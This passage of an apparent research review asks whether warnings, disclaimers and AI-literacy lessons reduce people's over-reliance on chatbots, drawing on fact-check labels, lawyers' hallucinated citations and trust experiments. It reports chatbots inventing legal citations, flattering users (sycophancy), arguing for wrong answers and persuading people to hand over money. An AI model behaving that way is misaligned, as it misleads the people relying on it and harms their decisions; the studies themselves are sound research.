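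### Fact-checkers and the people who distrust them

The best data on distrusted messengers come from social media, where professional fact-checkers label false posts. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined data from 21 experiments involving 14,133 people. Participants judged true and false news posts, either with no labels or with labels on most of the false posts. The table shows how much the labels reduced belief in the false posts and willingness to share them.

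| | Average reduction | Reduction among people with low trust in fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in false posts | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| Sharing of false posts | 24.7% | 16.7% |

These are relative reductions. If 40 in 100 people would believe a false post without a label, about 29 would believe it with one, on average. Among distrustful people, the number would fall from 40 to about 35. Distrust therefore reduced the labels' effect on belief by about half and their effect on sharing by about a third, but both effects remained statistically significant.

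*The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports two reasons the researchers suggested for this. People can accept a particular label while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general, and they may worry that sharing something with a warning on it will hurt their reputation. The second reason would explain why the labels affected what distrustful people shared more than what they believed. Concern for reputation is unlikely to make warnings about chatbots more effective, since nobody else sees the investor accept a wrong answer.

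The experiment in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) varied who gave warnings on social media posts: the platform itself, other users, an AI or fact-checkers. All four reduced people's trust in false information, and all but the warnings from other users made people less willing to share it. The AI's warnings were modestly more effective than the rest. But an earlier experiment by Yaqub and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that fact-checkers deterred sharing better than news media, the public or an AI did. So researchers do not agree on which messenger works best. The platform's own label, which is the closest of these to a chatbot maker's disclaimer, did reduce both trust and willingness to share.

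### One false post or a whole tool

A fact-checker's label applies to one post, while the FCA's notice applies to every answer a chatbot gives, and this difference in scope may matter more than who gives the warning.

Suppose a reader thinks a post is as likely to be true as false, and then sees a fact-checker's label calling it false. If she expects fact-checkers to label 80% of false posts and only 5% of true ones, her estimate of the chance that the post is true should drop from 50% to about 6%. If she suspects them of bias, she might expect them to label 80% of false posts and 40% of true ones, but her estimate should still drop to about 33%. She learns something from the label as long as she thinks fact-checkers are more likely to label a false post than a true one.

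Now suppose the investor trusts the FCA completely. Before reading its notice, she was certain that her chatbot errs in 0.1% of uses, and now she is certain that it errs in 2%. Her confidence that the savings limit on her screen is right falls from 99.9% to 98%. That might persuade her to spend a minute checking the figure, but it gives her no reason to reject it. Her belief moved by less than two percentage points, compared with 17 for the suspicious reader. A more trusted source would not move it further, because she already trusts the FCA completely.

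The fact-checker has also done the checking, while the FCA leaves it to the user. Fact-checkers can do this because thousands of people see the same post, but a chatbot writes each answer afresh, so the user is the first person to see it. This is consistent with the trickle-down economics experiment, in which correcting particular claims worked but discrediting AI as a source did not.

Ibrahim and colleagues note another difference between their sycophancy banners and fact-checkers' labels. Misinformation is about something outside the reader, but a flattering chatbot affects how users see themselves. The investor can stop believing a false story about a politician without hurting her pride. To discount the chatbot's view of her quarrel with her brother, she has to consider that she may have treated him badly.

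### Warnings with nobody's name on them

How much it matters who issues a warning about an AI tool is still mostly guesswork. Blanchard and colleagues' review lists what researchers varied in each of 18 studies, including explanations, sources, highlighting and general warnings, but does not list the issuer of the warning for any of them. The banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested named no issuer. They could have begun to test the issuer's effect by adding "according to the FCA" for some participants and "according to the maker of this chatbot" for others.

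This gap limits almost everything we can learn from experiments about third-party warnings. If many users ignore regulators because they think regulators don't understand AI, testing a notice with no name on it won't show that. The unnamed notice may seem more effective than a regulator's would be, or less effective than one from a source users respect.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Judges and bar associations have warned lawyers about AI. Lawyers have good reason to take these sources seriously, because they know legal work, belong to the same profession, do not sell chatbots and can punish anyone who ignores their warnings.

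In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, federal judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on two New York lawyers who had filed a brief full of court cases invented by ChatGPT. The story was widely reported. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalled suspecting at the time that it would "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake, and called that assumption naive.

More formal warnings followed. In 2024 the American Bar Association told lawyers that how much they must verify depends on the tool and the task, and that managers must set clear policies. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules to require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a California proposal for a similar duty and a Texas proposal under which anyone signing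 a filing would vouch for its citations.

Legal publishers have also used the narrower kind of warning. Castel attached one of the fake cases to his opinion, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal research databases, at first added the fake case's full text anyway and turned its citations into links, some of which led to other fake cases. They removed the text within days. Both now put a notice on any decision that discusses invented authorities, and don't link to the invented ones. By June 2026, according to UNC Law Library, only one other court had cited the fake case, while disciplining a lawyer. This is weak evidence that the notices work, because few people would have relied on such a notorious fake anyway.

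### A count that keeps rising

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has kept a public database of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings since April 2025. It held 1,434 cases in May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,334 by late November.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It does not try to cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings. It also leaves out any lawyer who read about *Mata* and has checked every citation since, so the total cannot show that nobody listens to warnings, although people often cite it as proof.

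The invented figures below show how the count could rise while the warnings were working well.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court filings written with AI | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that include an invented case | 2% | 0.5% |
| Filings with an invented case | 200 | 500 |
| Share of those that a court catches and discusses | 10% | 40% |
| Entries in the database | 20 | 200 |

Here the risk in each filing has fallen by three-quarters, yet the database has grown tenfold.

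Use of AI in law firms has grown. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that the share of law-firm attorneys who use AI at least three times a week rose from 27% in 2025 to 47% in 2026. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms over the summer) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers have probably also become better at spotting fake cases, now that they know to look for them.

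These figures allow a very rough estimate for American lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the database's entries on 12 October and found 207 involving American lawyers in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 462, or 2.2 times the 2025 total. The share of frequent users grew 1.7-fold, so cases per frequent user would be up by about 28%. An increase that small could easily come from better detection, or from frequent users giving AI more of their work.

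Most of the people in the database aren't lawyers. Of its 1,492 American entries in October, 885 involved people representing themselves. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million federal civil filings and found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widely available to 16.94% afterwards.

Many of these people may never have received a warning from a court. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson write in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that the instructions courts give to self-represented people do not mention AI, invented citations or the penalties for filing them. Their example is a New Jersey guide from December 2024. Someone who has read only that guide has not discounted the judges' warnings, so her case cannot show whether such warnings work.

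### A count that may now be falling

New cases have declined this year. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end at about 200.

Some of the decline may disappear as late entries are added. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, courts issued 1,406 of its decisions before April and another 435 between April and June. But the database held only 1,434 decisions in May, so it was probably missing at least a hundred that courts had already issued.

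If the decline is real, the warnings may not have caused it. Charlotin told Robert that he mostly credits better AI models and tools. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), by Liu and colleagues, gives some reason to doubt this. They tested eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT on 92 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. But ChatGPT has had several new models since GPT-5.1, so Charlotin may still be right about the tools people used later in 2026.

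Mistakes may also have become harder to catch. If a chatbot cites a real case for a point the case doesn't support, checking that the case exists won't reveal the mistake. Hicks notes that someone has to read the case to notice the problem.

### Rates and surveys

A rate would be more informative than a count, but the only one available comes from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms. Its *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) reports about 955 documented American cases out of roughly 40 million filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. This rate reveals little about warnings, though it is reassuring about the courts as a whole. The 40 million include an unknown number of cases in which nobody used AI, and the 955 include only those in which someone was caught. There is also no comparison group of unwarned lawyers.

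Surveys show that lawyers have heard the warnings about AI. LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, a 2026 survey of 543 legal professionals in Britain, found that 94% used AI. Concern about errors and invented material had risen to 83%, according to Hilborne (2026), in *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors*, while one in ten described themselves as dependent on AI. Regular use has apparently not reassured the profession, though one might expect it to if good experience outweighed warnings. But these are opinions, and they do not show whether worried lawyers check their citations.

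LexisNexis also stands to gain from the worry, because it sells AI tools built on its own legal database. In its survey, 81% of people said they felt more comfortable with AI grounded in legal sources. But in an evaluation cited in *Commit or Abstain?*, legal research tools of this kind still gave invented or false material on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models in earlier research. A lawyer who responds to warnings about ChatGPT by switching to a specialist tool and no longer checking its answers has misunderstood the warnings.

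To learn whether the warnings work, someone would have to check a random sample of filings, including those that no judge questioned. AI could do much of the checking. Liu and colleagues tested a GPT-5 agent that could search legal databases, and it caught every non-existent citation they had planted but only 18.2% of wrong page references. Researchers could compare Florida filings from before and after the state's new rule with filings in a state that made no change. Invented cases are probably rare, so the samples would have to be large. If the rule cut the share of affected filings from 0.5% to 0.25%, researchers would need more than 9,000 filings from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in Florida alone.

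### When the messenger can punish

Even a good audit would test the effect of more than the warning, because judges can penalise lawyers in ways that the FCA cannot penalise an investor who trusts her chatbot. In Vaquill AI's count, 116 of the 587 entries for American lawyers recorded a professional sanction. Where the database gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, after they repeatedly denied that AI might have caused their errors.

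Some judges think the penalties are too light. Liu and colleagues quote a 2025 decision by a federal court in Indiana that called for heavier ones because lesser sanctions had been "insufficient to deter the conduct". The judge may be right, but courts see only the lawyers whom earlier penalties failed to deter.

Individual cases can at least show that inattention is not always the cause. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose court filing quoted passages that did not appear in the cases he cited. When he found out, he removed the quotation marks but left his misleading description of the cases unchanged, and the court made him pay $2,500 himself. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and a training programme that more than 200 employees had taken.

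## Does teaching people about AI change how they use it?

The lawyer's firm had both warned and trained its staff, and the misleading filing still happened. One case proves little about training in general, but researchers have now tested several kinds of AI literacy lesson. These lessons last from a few minutes to several weeks and teach people how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them.

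Unlike a notice, a lesson can explain to the investor why a chatbot might confidently give last year's savings limit, and let her practise catching such mistakes. If people ignore warnings mainly because they skim them, lessons should work better. The lessons described here all came from universities or research institutes, which neither made nor sold the chatbots, so they are closer to third-party warnings than most of the notices in earlier experiments.

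### Reading about a chatbot's faults

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short text on 36 Estonian students in their final year of school. Nineteen spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading about how ChatGPT produces text, what it gets wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real errors. The other 17 read only a general introduction, which took about a minute. All the students then attempted eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, and decided whether to use it. ChatGPT's answer was wrong for four of the puzzles.

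| | Read the lesson | Read only the introduction | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% | −7 (−27 to 13) |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% | +18 (2 to 33) |

The fall in over-reliance was not statistically significant, but the rise in under-reliance was. Taken at face value, these results mean the lesson did more harm than good. Students who read it handled about 4.6 of the eight answers well, compared with 5.0 for the others. The gap would be wider with a more accurate chatbot. If ChatGPT had been right on 95 of 100 puzzles and the students had reacted the same way, those who read the lesson would have handled about 63 answers well and the others about 79.

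The sample is too small to support such precise conclusions. With groups this size, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was nearly one standard deviation. The observed difference in over-reliance was a quarter of a standard deviation, which would take about 250 students per group to detect reliably. The lesson could have cut over-reliance by as much as 27 points or raised it by as much as 13. The evidence that it increased under-reliance is stronger, but the increase could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

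In the experiment, students still accepted about half of ChatGPT's wrong answers after four minutes of reading that included examples of its errors.

The results are compatible with students becoming equally warier of right and wrong answers after the lesson. Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson simply made students trust ChatGPT less, because students should then have accepted fewer wrong answers as well. But students did accept fewer, by 7 points, and the interval easily includes a fall of 18.

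Students may also have learned little new from the lesson. Those who read it said they had learned more than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations and risks. They also didn't take longer to decide. Across both groups, students who took longer accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones, so advice to slow down might only make people warier.

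People can skim a lesson too. Puppart and Aru excluded five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the text. This made for a fairer test of the text, but it removed the least patient readers from only one of the two groups.

Puppart and Aru review earlier research in which texts worked better. In 2021, Chiang and Yin found that people relied less on a machine-learning model's wrong advice after reading a short caution that such models do worse on unfamiliar data. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel reported that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

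Several differences might explain this. The 2021 caution described a situation where the model was likely to fail, which gave people a reason to doubt some answers more than others. That experiment and Chiang and Yin's later study of lessons, *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022), also came before ChatGPT. Their participants took advice from machine-learning models, whereas the Estonian students saw a well-known chatbot's plausible arguments for its wrong answers. Morrill and Noetel studied university students, who may have benefited more from a text. The results also may not conflict, since the Estonian experiment was too small to rule out a substantial benefit.

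### Practising on the tool

A longer lesson with practice had more encouraging results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. In a two-hour workshop, pupils learned why chatbots give incomplete or wrong answers. Working in small groups, they then predicted whether a draft question would get a good answer from a chatbot, tried it, judged the result and improved the question if necessary.

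Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question to type in, but half the suggestions left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of these vague suggestions, compared with 66.7% for the others. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Overall, workshop pupils therefore accepted roughly 21% of the vague suggestions without asking a follow-up question, compared with 48% for the others.

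The workshop seems to have taught pupils some skill as well as suspicion. Untrained pupils scored about 4 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good suggestion with their own question than when they used the suggestion. Trained pupils showed no such drop. Asking follow-up questions was also associated with better answers, but only among trained pupils. The overall benefit was modest. Trained pupils' final scores averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for untrained pupils (*p* = 0.040).

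The workshop may not explain all of these differences, because the school assigned whole classes to it by timetable and the trained classes may already have been better at science. The analysis also treated pupils as independent of their classmates, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and the researchers excluded 19 who did not finish the exercises. Nobody tested the pupils again after the second day, so the study cannot show whether the effect lasted.

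The study measured behaviour, but that behaviour would not protect the investor. Pupils had the science problem in front of them and could see when the chatbot's answer didn't address it, but the investor's question about the savings limit is clear, and last year's figure looks like a complete answer. A follow-up question also goes back to the same chatbot. Clerc and colleagues did not try to teach pupils to check facts elsewhere or to recognise sycophancy.

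Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught people about sycophancy and tested whether they made better decisions. They recruited 60 adults with an average age of 50 and little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked a set of items in each of four imaginary survival situations, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, then submitted a final version.

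Between the second and third tasks, everyone watched a short video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. Another video gave 28 of them general tips for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned ways to counter sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of a prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence.

People's errors carried over into the chatbot's advice. Their first rankings included an average of 2.2 items that experts had not chosen, and each additional wrong item was associated with about 0.25 more wrong items in the chatbot's recommendations. When people had received the sycophancy training, the odds that the chatbot put their wrong items in the same positions as they had were about three-quarters lower than in the group given general tips. But the chatbot was no less likely to include those items somewhere in its ranking, and people's final decisions did not improve.

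Even the reduced copying may partly have been a return to normal, because the sycophancy group's rankings had matched the chatbot's unusually closely before the training. The experiment also can't show whether general teaching about sycophancy was better than none, because everyone watched the first video.

The training may have failed to improve decisions for the same reason that banners about sycophancy did little. Someone who asks a chatbot to criticise her list may still not hear about an item she never thought to include.

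### When knowledge goes up and persuasion goes down

If lessons about AI work by increasing knowledge, the people who end up knowing more should also be the ones who change their behaviour. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, using a lesson in which people play the role of a language model in training. Over about 15 minutes, players choose the next word in a text, imitate example answers, and then pick the reply that a simulated judge of human preferences would favour. A score on the screen changes with their choices. Some exercises cover persuasion, including how chatbots use emotional appeals.

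In one experiment, 141 American adults took a role-playing lesson and 133 watched a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then tried to get each person to donate to a charity, hand over money for no particular cause, or book a hotel it was promoting. The odds that it succeeded were 42% lower in the role-playing group (95% interval: 4% to 65% lower). If the chatbot would have persuaded 50 people out of 100 without the lesson, it would persuade about 37 with it. The researchers recorded people's decisions, though participants knew they would not lose any real money.

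Role-players also rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 out of 70 compared with 51.4. But neither this increase nor any change in their trust in AI explained why they were less persuaded. People who rated their literacy higher were not significantly harder to persuade. These ratings reflected what people thought they knew, so the lesson could still have taught them something useful that the questionnaire didn't measure.

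The exercises on persuasion may have mattered more than the role-playing. Orchinik and Rand reduced a chatbot's political influence by warning people in only a few sentences, and Fan and colleagues did not compare their lesson with a simple warning. Some of the effect may have been general wariness, since role-players were less likely to give to the charity as well as to pay the chatbot that had no cause. Fan and colleagues did find signs of better judgement, but these were mostly differences in how people rated the chatbots.

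Clerc and colleagues also found that pupils' questionnaire answers about AI and about their own thinking did not reliably predict who asked follow-up questions, and had almost no correlation with final scores (0.01 and 0.04). Knowing about AI may even make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which AI-literate users overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. A lesson that mainly makes people feel competent could therefore make them less inclined to check.

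### From the course to the job

Most of these studies tested people within minutes or days. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed the work of 87 university educators for up to a year and a half. The educators took an online course designed to take about four hours a week for nine weeks. One assignment was to build a chatbot for their own work by writing instructions for it. They made 214 chatbots, and Xiao and colleagues analysed 17,407 messages that the educators, their colleagues and other users exchanged with them.

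The educators mostly used the techniques that the course had made easy. The course gave them a template with a space for the chatbot's role, and 88% of the chatbots' instructions specified one. It also taught them to include worked examples and request step-by-step reasoning, but the template had no space for these. Only 31% of the instructions included examples, and 2% included a request for step-by-step reasoning. Of the 187 sets of instructions that went beyond the unedited template, 9.6% mentioned that a chatbot might make things up.

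The educators' testing had a similar gap. They had already tried 91% of the ordinary ways people later used the chatbots. But Xiao and colleagues also identified 23 patterns of attempted misuse across 14 chatbots, such as trying to get a chatbot to write an assignment, and educators had tested only six of them.

In 92% of the cases where chatbots wrongly gave users direct answers, the educators who built them had already written instructions forbidding it. But of the eight chatbots that users pressed for answers, the educators had tested only two this way.

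This resembles the investor agreeing that chatbots make mistakes but not checking the savings limit. Xiao and colleagues did not observe the educators before the course or compare them with untrained colleagues, so this does not show that the course failed. The educators may have tested more than they would have without it. More testing did not clearly help, since among the 36 chatbots that reached their intended users, those that educators had tested more did not fail less often.

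### How much people use AI, and how

Surveys can show whether people who know more about AI use it differently, but not whether teaching them would change how they use it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) generally found across seven studies that people who knew more about AI wanted to use it less. In each of four groups they asked to predict the relationship, between 64% and 74% of people expected the opposite.

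In one study, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI, then rated on a five-point scale how far they would let a chatbot write their assignments. Students who got ten more questions right gave ratings about half a point lower, on average. The correlation was about −0.23, so knowledge accounted for only around 5% of the variation in ratings. In another study of 401 online workers, those with lower scores reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

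Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. People who know little about AI are more awed when it does something that seems to require human qualities, such as writing a poem. They are keener to use it even though they think it is less capable and fear it more. For tasks that don't seem to require human qualities, people who knew more about AI were more receptive. Looking up a savings limit is probably closer to this kind of task, so a lesson on AI might make the investor more willing to ask a chatbot about it.

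A keen user of AI might still check everything it produces, so willingness to use AI doesn't establish over-reliance. A study of clinicians' decisions offers slightly more direct evidence. According to Puppart and Aru, Jacobs and colleagues found in 2021 that clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched an AI's recommendation as those who were extremely familiar with it. But the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as experience.

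Even when a lesson changes beliefs about AI, its effect on use may be hard to predict. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), 470 people watched either no video or a short one that presented chatbots as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video were more likely to think chatbots have mental capacities, such as intentions and memory. A follow-up with 604 people confirmed this, but the researchers described the effects on reliance as "nuanced".

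In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, Hossain (2026) distinguishes how much students rely on AI from how they rely on it. Hossain surveyed 382 undergraduates at an American university and sorted them into four types. Strategic users check the output and stay in control of their writing. Instrumental users use AI for limited tasks such as rephrasing, and Dialogic users treat it as a thinking partner. Dependent users let AI do the writing and revise little.

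How much students relied on AI depended mainly on how valuable they thought it was and how well they expected to do with it, and to a lesser extent on their experience with it. Once Hossain took these factors into account, AI literacy predicted the type of reliance but not the amount. For each extra point of literacy on a seven-point scale, the odds that a student was Dependent rather than Strategic were about 89% lower.

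That figure is uncertain. Only 17 students were Dependent, and the 95% interval for the fall runs from 63% to 97%. All the data are self-reported, and the questions overlap. The literacy scale asked students whether they could detect errors in AI output, and the scale for Strategic use asked whether they verified facts, so a student who overrates herself would agree with both.

Self-ratings may also explain an apparent conflict with Tully and colleagues. Before Hossain adjusted for experience, students with higher literacy scores relied on AI more. Those scores were based on students' ratings of themselves and included past exposure to AI, whereas Tully and colleagues tested what people knew.

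The link between perceived value and use fits the view that good experience outweighs warnings. But Hossain surveyed students only once, so frequent use could also have led them to value AI more.

### Knowledge, practice or habit

The lessons differed in length, content and what the researchers measured afterwards.

| Study | Length | What people did | When tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
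| Puppart and Aru | About 4 minutes | Read a text | Immediately | More right answers rejected; effect on wrong ones unclear |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Two videos | Watched advice on prompts | Same session | Less exact copying of errors, but no better decisions |
| Fan and colleagues | About 15 minutes | Played a model in training | Same session | Less persuasion by a chatbot |
| Clerc and colleagues | 2 hours | Practised questioning a chatbot | Two days later | More follow-up questions and slightly better answers |
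| Xiao and colleagues | Nine-week course | Built and tested chatbots | Up to 18 months | Effect of training unknown |

Practice seems most likely to work, because the two lessons with the most promising results both gave people something to do. But both also took longer than the text, and the studies measured different things. The closest to a direct comparison is the sunscreen experiment described earlier, in which an explanation protected people better when an activity followed it, though the activity may have helped simply by adding time.

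Practice also seems to teach narrow skills. The French pupils had practised improving questions, and they did the same in the test. The educators tried out their chatbots as cooperative users would, and missed what uncooperative users would do. None of the four shorter lessons had people practise checking a chatbot's answer against an outside source, which is what the investor most needs to do. Ten minutes of looking up real figures might help her more than an hour-long lesson on how language models predict words.

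Users need to know that chatbots get tax limits wrong before they can practise checking those limits. But knowing this is not enough to make users check, and a lesson that teaches them only that chatbots are unreliable may make them reject good answers as well.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether practice turns into a habit. Pupils were tested after two days, before they could learn from months of good answers that follow-up questions are usually unnecessary. Lessons about AI might fade as caution did in the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, where students were refusing far fewer risky apps after three weeks even though they still rated the dangers as serious.

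## What still works once a user trusts the tool?

What the investor learns in a lesson has to compete with the good answers she gets afterwards. Some measures avoid this problem by acting while she reads an answer, so she has nothing to remember. Some of these warn her by giving her a reason to doubt the answer, and others change the task, for example by making her wait or by putting a way to check the answer next to it. In the experiments on these measures, the notices and buttons were part of the tool, so the warnings were closer to disclaimers than to third-party warnings.

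### Errors that come early or late

A user's trust may depend on when she sees a tool's errors as well as how many she sees. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) tested this with 116 people and a simulated system that named insects and spiders in photographs. About half the participants had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the rest knew little about the subject. Everyone saw the same 40 photographs, of which the system named 19 correctly. Some saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. Nobody received a warning. The study recorded participants' opinions, mainly through trust ratings after every five photographs.

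Some experts saw the correct labels first. They trusted the system at the start and lost trust as the errors arrived. Others saw the errors first and distrusted it, and their trust hardly recovered even though the last 19 labels were all correct. One of them noticed the improvement but wrote that the earlier mistakes had been "too scandalous".

Averaged over the whole session, trust was much higher among the experts who saw the correct labels first, but part of that gap comes from the averaging itself. Someone who simply reported the percentage of labels that had been right so far would give eight reports averaging about 80% if the correct labels came first and 17% if the errors did, although the final percentage is 47.5% in both cases. The accuracy estimates that the experts gave after the last photograph are a fairer test, because by then they all had the same evidence. Those who had seen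 the correct labels first still gave significantly higher estimates. On a final questionnaire about trust, the effect of order across all participants fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.055).

The order did not significantly affect the novices' trust ratings. They trusted the system either way and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they couldn't tell when it was wrong. The investor is more like the novices than the experts. If her chatbot had given her last year's savings limit in its first answer, she would still have formed a good first impression of it.

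No published experiment appears to have repeated this test with a chatbot by giving people the same errors in a different order. In the closest experiment, Yazan and colleagues gave people six factual questions, a chatbot and free use of the web. Whether the chatbot's first answer was right or wrong had no significant effect on how often people later agreed with the chatbot or checked its answers. But nobody told them which answers were wrong, so many of them may not have formed a first impression.

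### When users learn that an answer was wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that telling people the correct answers makes a large difference. They varied how many errors a chatbot made, but not when it made them. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly on physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot told to argue for a particular answer. The researchers warned all participants that the chatbot "may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically.

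In the third experiment, the fifth conversation was about a question the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many of the students who talked to it gave up their correct answer.

| | Chatbot had been right four times | Chatbot had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
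| Students did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

The chatbot's record made no significant difference when students didn't learn the correct answers. Students who did learn them became far more resistant to a chatbot that had misled them, but easier to mislead if it had been right. Those who knew it had been right four times gave up a correct answer 29 percentage points more often than students who had talked to an equally good chatbot without learning the correct answers (95% interval roughly 10 to 48 points, with about 50 people in each group). Knowing that a tool has been right can therefore leave someone more exposed to its next error, as the first view predicts.

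Students' opinions of the chatbots also didn't match their behaviour. In the second experiment, nobody learned the correct answers, but students still rated an always-wrong chatbot as wrong more often than an always-right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But on the final question, they followed the two about equally often, 89% and 90% of the time.

These participants had used the chatbot for only minutes, but they seem to have trusted it a lot from the start. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 won 83% of its first disagreements with people who had never talked to it before, while human advisers won 50%. Most of those first arguments were for the right answer, so people were often wise to give way. Still, Jones and colleagues conclude that people generally start with high trust in a chatbot and lose it when they see errors, rather than building it slowly. A short laboratory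 study with a new tool may therefore resemble the investor's situation more than its length suggests.

### Doubts that appear only when trust is high

If too much trust is the problem, a tool could raise doubts only when its user trusts it too much. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this on lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw an AI's answer and stated confidence, and could then change their own answer. Afterwards they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was usually a simulation that was right on 64% to 71% of problems.

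Doctors' trust in the AI affected whether they accepted its diagnoses. They switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

In one version, whenever someone's trust reached 9 or 10, the AI added a reason why its answer might be wrong. For example, a diagnosis of laryngitis came with the caveat that the pain was mainly around one tonsil. This reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10% to 23%, depending on the task. In another version, the AI gave reasons for its answer when trust was low, and people rejected fewer correct answers.

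A smaller test used a real language model, Llama 3.1, with 30 people in each group. When trust was high, the share of wrong answers people accepted fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. When trust was low, the share of right answers they rejected fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. The paper gives no significance test for these results.

Caveats shown with every answer helped less than caveats shown only when users' trust was high. When the AI overstated its confidence, trusting users who always saw caveats did worse than users who saw none. This could be because users got used to the caveats, or because some of the caveats were poor, since the model had to argue against right answers as well as wrong ones.

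The main comparison is weaker because it covers only moments when trust was high. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but a caveat can lower someone's trust and so change who appears in later high-trust moments. The benefit was smaller when the comparison included all disagreements, though it appeared in almost every setting.

A real chatbot would also have trouble detecting when to step in. Participants rated their trust after every problem, which few people would tolerate at home. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the session history, but the estimates correlated only weakly to moderately with people's ratings (0.25 to 0.51) and were poor at detecting very high trust. The estimates also used the correct answers, which a chatbot does not have when its user asks about a savings limit.

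The session took about 15 to 20 minutes, so nobody had used the tool for long. People's wider experience of AI seems to have made little difference. On the science questions, over-reliance was between 27% and 30% regardless of how often they normally used AI.

### A check within reach

A tool can also make its answers easier to verify. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to help test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question and received false information. One group saw only the answer, and a second also saw a small icon warning that it might be incorrect. A third had to click a button that checked the answer against evidence before continuing, and a fourth could choose whether to click a similar button. The study then measured participants' opinions by asking how credible they found the information.

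*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that trust fell only among people who clicked the icon, and that nearly half clicked it when they had the choice. People believed the information more when the assistant had a chattier style, even though some of the false claims were extreme, such as that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer.

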